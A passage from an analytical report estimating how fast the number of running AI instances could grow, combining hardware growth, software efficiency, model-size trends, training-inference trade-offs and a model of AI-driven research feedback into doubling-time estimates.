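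Of these, the rate of 1.17 is the closest to g_e, the growth rate of software efficiency.

### Larger models and longer tasks

An operator who always runs the newest model may benefit little from these savings. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because frontier models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending on inference.

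If chips became 1.3 times as cost-effective each year and markups stayed the same, the compute per question rose by a factor of at least 3.9 a year. The world's computing capacity recently grew by a factor of 2.6 a year. At those rates, the number of questions that all the world's chips could answer with the best model would fall by a third each year. The estimate for compute per question is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, from a period when developers were introducing reasoning models, so the trend may not have continued.

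Using more tokens per task reduces the number of human-equivalent workers but does not directly reduce the number of instances. An instance writing 35 tokens per second is still one instance if it takes ten times as long to finish a task. However, long reasoning lengthens the context, which increases the hardware each instance needs.

This burden may be temporary for any particular ability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly after models first reach it. The paper responds to the philosopher Toby Ord and accepts much of his argument that reinforcement learning unlocks new tasks largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs.

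Model size is easier to project. Tadepalli cites growth in training compute of 4.5 times a year. Under the square-root rule, model size then grows by a factor of 2.1 a year, so the hardware needed per instance grows at a continuous rate of 0.75 per year. If the developer always uses the extra compute to build the largest sensible model, only more efficient serving offsets this growth, and overtraining and distillation do not.

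As a rough check, the average list price per token of the models on sale in Zhu's data rose at 0.07 per year. If the cost of computing fell by a factor of 1.3 each year (a rate of 0.26) and markups stayed the same, the compute used per token grew at 0.33 per year. Growth in model size seems to have slightly outweighed the savings from better software. If rising rents instead kept the cost of computing flat, compute per token grew at only 0.07 per year.

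The choice of model can affect hardware needs more than several years of software efficiency gains. In the earlier comparison of agents on the world's chips, one instance of Claude Fable 5 needed about as much hardware as 30 to 60 instances of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Software efficiency, at a growth rate of 1.17 per year, would take about three years to make up that difference.

### Train once, deploy many

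A developer trains a model once but can run any number of copies. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, writing for Epoch AI, argue that extra compute therefore lets the developer both run more copies and train a model that makes better use of each unit of inference compute.

They start with two assumptions. For a given model, doubling inference compute I doubles output. Developers can also trade training compute T for inference compute, so that dividing T by x and multiplying I by x^c leaves output unchanged. Setting x equal to T shows that output is proportional to

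I × T^c

Erdil and Besiroglu put c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. The estimate that Tadepalli cites would put it between 0.5 and 1.

Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ operations for training and the same amount for inference. Doubling only the inference compute doubles output. If c is 1, doubling both quadruples output, because the company has twice the inference compute and gets twice as much output from each unit of it.

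The number of instances the company can run depends on how it uses the extra training compute. If it trains a smaller model with the same ability as before, it could run four times as many instances. If it follows the Chinchilla rule, its new model is 1.4 times as large, so twice the inference compute supports only 1.4 times as many instances, though each can do more.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect the trade-off to hold over only a few orders of magnitude, and no amount of training could reduce the arithmetic needed per token below some minimum. Their argument still applies if training and inference compute grow together, because the ratio between them stays within the range where the trade-off holds.

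They also consider an economy in which AI makes all the computer chips and all output goes into making more chips. Each doubling of the chip stock eventually doubles training compute, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^c. With c = 1 and half the chips used for training, the stock in their example becomes infinite after only 2.3 times its initial doubling time, which is impossible in a real economy. The example leaves out wear on the chips and assumes that output grows in proportion to the number of AI workers.

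The measured rate of 1.17 already includes overtraining and distillation, so adding this effect to it would count it twice. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and c is between 0.5 and 1, that growth alone would raise efficiency at a rate of 0.75 to 1.5 per year. Much of the apparent software progress may therefore depend on growth in training hardware, and would slow if that hardware stopped growing.

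### Could AI research outrun hardware?

If AI instances can do AI research, they can reduce the compute that inference needs, and the same chips can then run more AI researchers. Tadepalli calls efficiency gains "population growth for AI labor". If this feedback loop is strong enough, the population could grow faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post by a contributor to the AI 2027 scenario, makes the case for such a loop. About half of the growth in AI since 2020 has come from better algorithms, which do not require new factories. AI researchers could speed up this work and then benefit from the results.

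The main objection is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A million extra researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

The blog post accepts part of this objection but argues that faster or better researchers could still get more from each experiment. When the AI 2027 team asked human researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants and no extra compute, most said "somewhat faster". The team expects these small gains to compound, leading to superintelligence in about a year. The survey is weak evidence for that, because growth can accelerate only if a modest speed-up produces further speed-ups.

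Economists have tried to measure how easily research labour can replace compute, with conflicting results. Tadepalli cites two estimates by Whitfill and Wu of the elasticity of substitution between them. An estimate of 2.58, based on all research compute, implies that extra researchers can make up for scarce compute. The other estimate is about zero, which implies that they cannot, and is based on how many experiments a laboratory can run at the scale of the largest models.

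Past algorithmic progress also seems to have depended on scale. In another study that Tadepalli cites, Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without specific innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. The rest came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. This supports the objection, but the study concerns training, and inference may be different.

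### A test of the feedback loop

Tadepalli's model, which holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed, has two conditions for accelerating growth. The first is that AI takes over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough. METR found that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubled every 131 days from 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work, and attributes 46% of the growth in task length to software. On these figures, progress is about 3.5 times as fast as the condition requires.

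The second condition is that efficiency grows faster than research effort:

ρ = g_e / g_R > 1

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli averages four estimates of efficiency growth to get 0.92 per year, with half the weight on the 1.17 from *The Price of Progress*. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown at 0.86 per year. The ratio ρ is therefore 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely enough to pay for the next doubling.

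In simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, ρ had a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. Uncertainty about efficiency growth affected the outcome most. Both conditions held in 85% of cases when efficiency growth was in the top fifth, and in none when it was slowest.

Acceleration would also be slow if ρ were just above 1. When AI does nearly all the research and efficiency is the tighter constraint, the model implies that each doubling of the population multiplies its growth rate by at most 2^(1 − 1/ρ). This maximum increase is less than 5% for ρ = 1.07 and 52% for ρ = 2.52.

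The model leaves out compute for experiments. In an appendix, Tadepalli includes it and gives research growth as 1.15 per year, which would lower ρ to 0.80.

Even a value below 1 could raise r considerably while hardware is growing. Suppose AI instances do nearly all the research, so research effort grows at the same rate as the population. Efficiency then grows at ρr, and the total is r = g_H + ρr, or

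r = g_H / (1 − ρ)

If research is instead limited by experiments, and compute for experiments grows with the hardware stock, efficiency grows at only ρg_H and r = g_H(1 + ρ). With hardware growth of 0.96 per year, the results are:

| ρ | r if AI labour limits research | r if experiments limit research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 1.75 (doubling in 4.8 months) | 1.39 (6.0 months) |
| 0.80 | 4.8 (1.7 months) | 1.73 (4.8 months) |
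| 1.07 | Keeps accelerating | 1.99 (4.2 months) |

These long-run rates use the same ρ in both columns for simplicity. As long as ρ is below 1, r is proportional to g_H, so if hardware stopped growing, the population would eventually stop growing too. Software could still supply most of the growth until then.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that part of the loop is already working. AI companies report that their models speed up research, and the length of tasks that models can complete has grown quickly. But in October 2026 David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that AI could not yet automate AI research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test the following month in which none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch AI's standard for employees on real tasks from its own work.

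That test did not measure AI research specifically, and models can greatly speed up research without replacing a whole employee. The evidence on automation is therefore more favourable to rapid growth than the evidence on efficiency. There is still no clear sign that inference efficiency has begun to accelerate, and Zhu's flat index for early 2026 is some evidence that it has not.

### Combined estimates

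If software, model size and the share of chips in use don't change, r equals the growth rate of hardware. Using the earlier figures, growth in arithmetic speed of 2.6 times a year gives an r of 0.96, or a doubling time of 8.7 months. Growth in agentic inference capacity of 4.6 times a year gives an r of 1.53, or a doubling time of 5.4 months.

Adding 1.17 for software to the higher hardware rate would probably count some chip improvements twice. Gundlach and colleagues removed only gains in chips' ordinary price-performance from their estimate of algorithmic progress, so any efficiency that newer chips gained from better memory or links remained in it. The overlap could be as large as 0.57 per year, the difference between the two hardware rates. Its size is uncertain because the estimates cover different periods, but starting from the lower rate, 0.96, avoids the double counting.

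Using the fall in prices to measure software efficiency would cause a larger error. Combining Roodman's factor of 13 a year with hardware growth of 4.6 times a year would give an r of 4.09, or a doubling every two months. Part of that growth would come from lower markups, and part from counting chip improvements twice.

The table combines the terms for three populations. The first two assume that the share of chips in use stays constant.

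| Case | Hardware | Software minus need per instance | Share in use | r per year | Range of r | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed ability | 0.96 | +1.17 | 0 | 2.13 | 1.39–2.87 | 3.9 months |
| Newest models | 0.96 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.21–1.38 | 13 months |
| Weak demand, fixed ability | 0.96 | +1.17 | −1.62 | 0.51 | 0.11–0.89 | 16 months |

In the fixed-ability case, operators keep switching to the most efficient model that can do the same work, and context lengths do not change. The range comes from the 90% interval for algorithmic progress. The rate would probably be higher for a new ability and lower for an old one.

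The central estimate for the newest models uses the rise in compute per token implied by Zhu's average prices. At the low end, model size grows at 0.75 per year and better software offsets none of that growth. At the high end, the full efficiency gain of 1.17 applies to the newest models, which is optimistic because part of that gain comes from using smaller models.

If customers will not pay for all the instances that the chips could run, the population is their total spending divided by the price of an instance. The fall in prices is then the right measure, and growth in the chip supply adds nothing directly. With constant spending, Zhu's index gives an r of 0.51.

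In that case, the chips' capacity would grow much faster than demand for it, and the share of it in use would fall by about 80% in a year. Owners would probably respond by cutting prices or ordering fewer chips. If customers switched to the cheapest models and prices kept falling by a factor of 13 a year, the same spending would soon buy more instances than the hardware could run. Constant spending also doesn't match recent experience, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year.

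Software efficiency and model size affect r most. Going from one end of the interval for algorithmic progress to the other changes r by 1.48. Counting the newest models instead of models of fixed ability changes it by 1.50. The choice of hardware measure changes it by at most 0.57.

Longer contexts could matter almost as much for a few years. If the average context grew from 8,000 to 119,000 tokens over two years, as in the earlier example, r for the fixed-ability case would be 0.89 instead of 2.13 until contexts stopped growing.

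After three years at the central rates, a population of fixed ability would be about 600 times its starting size, while one that always ran the newest models would be about seven times its starting size.
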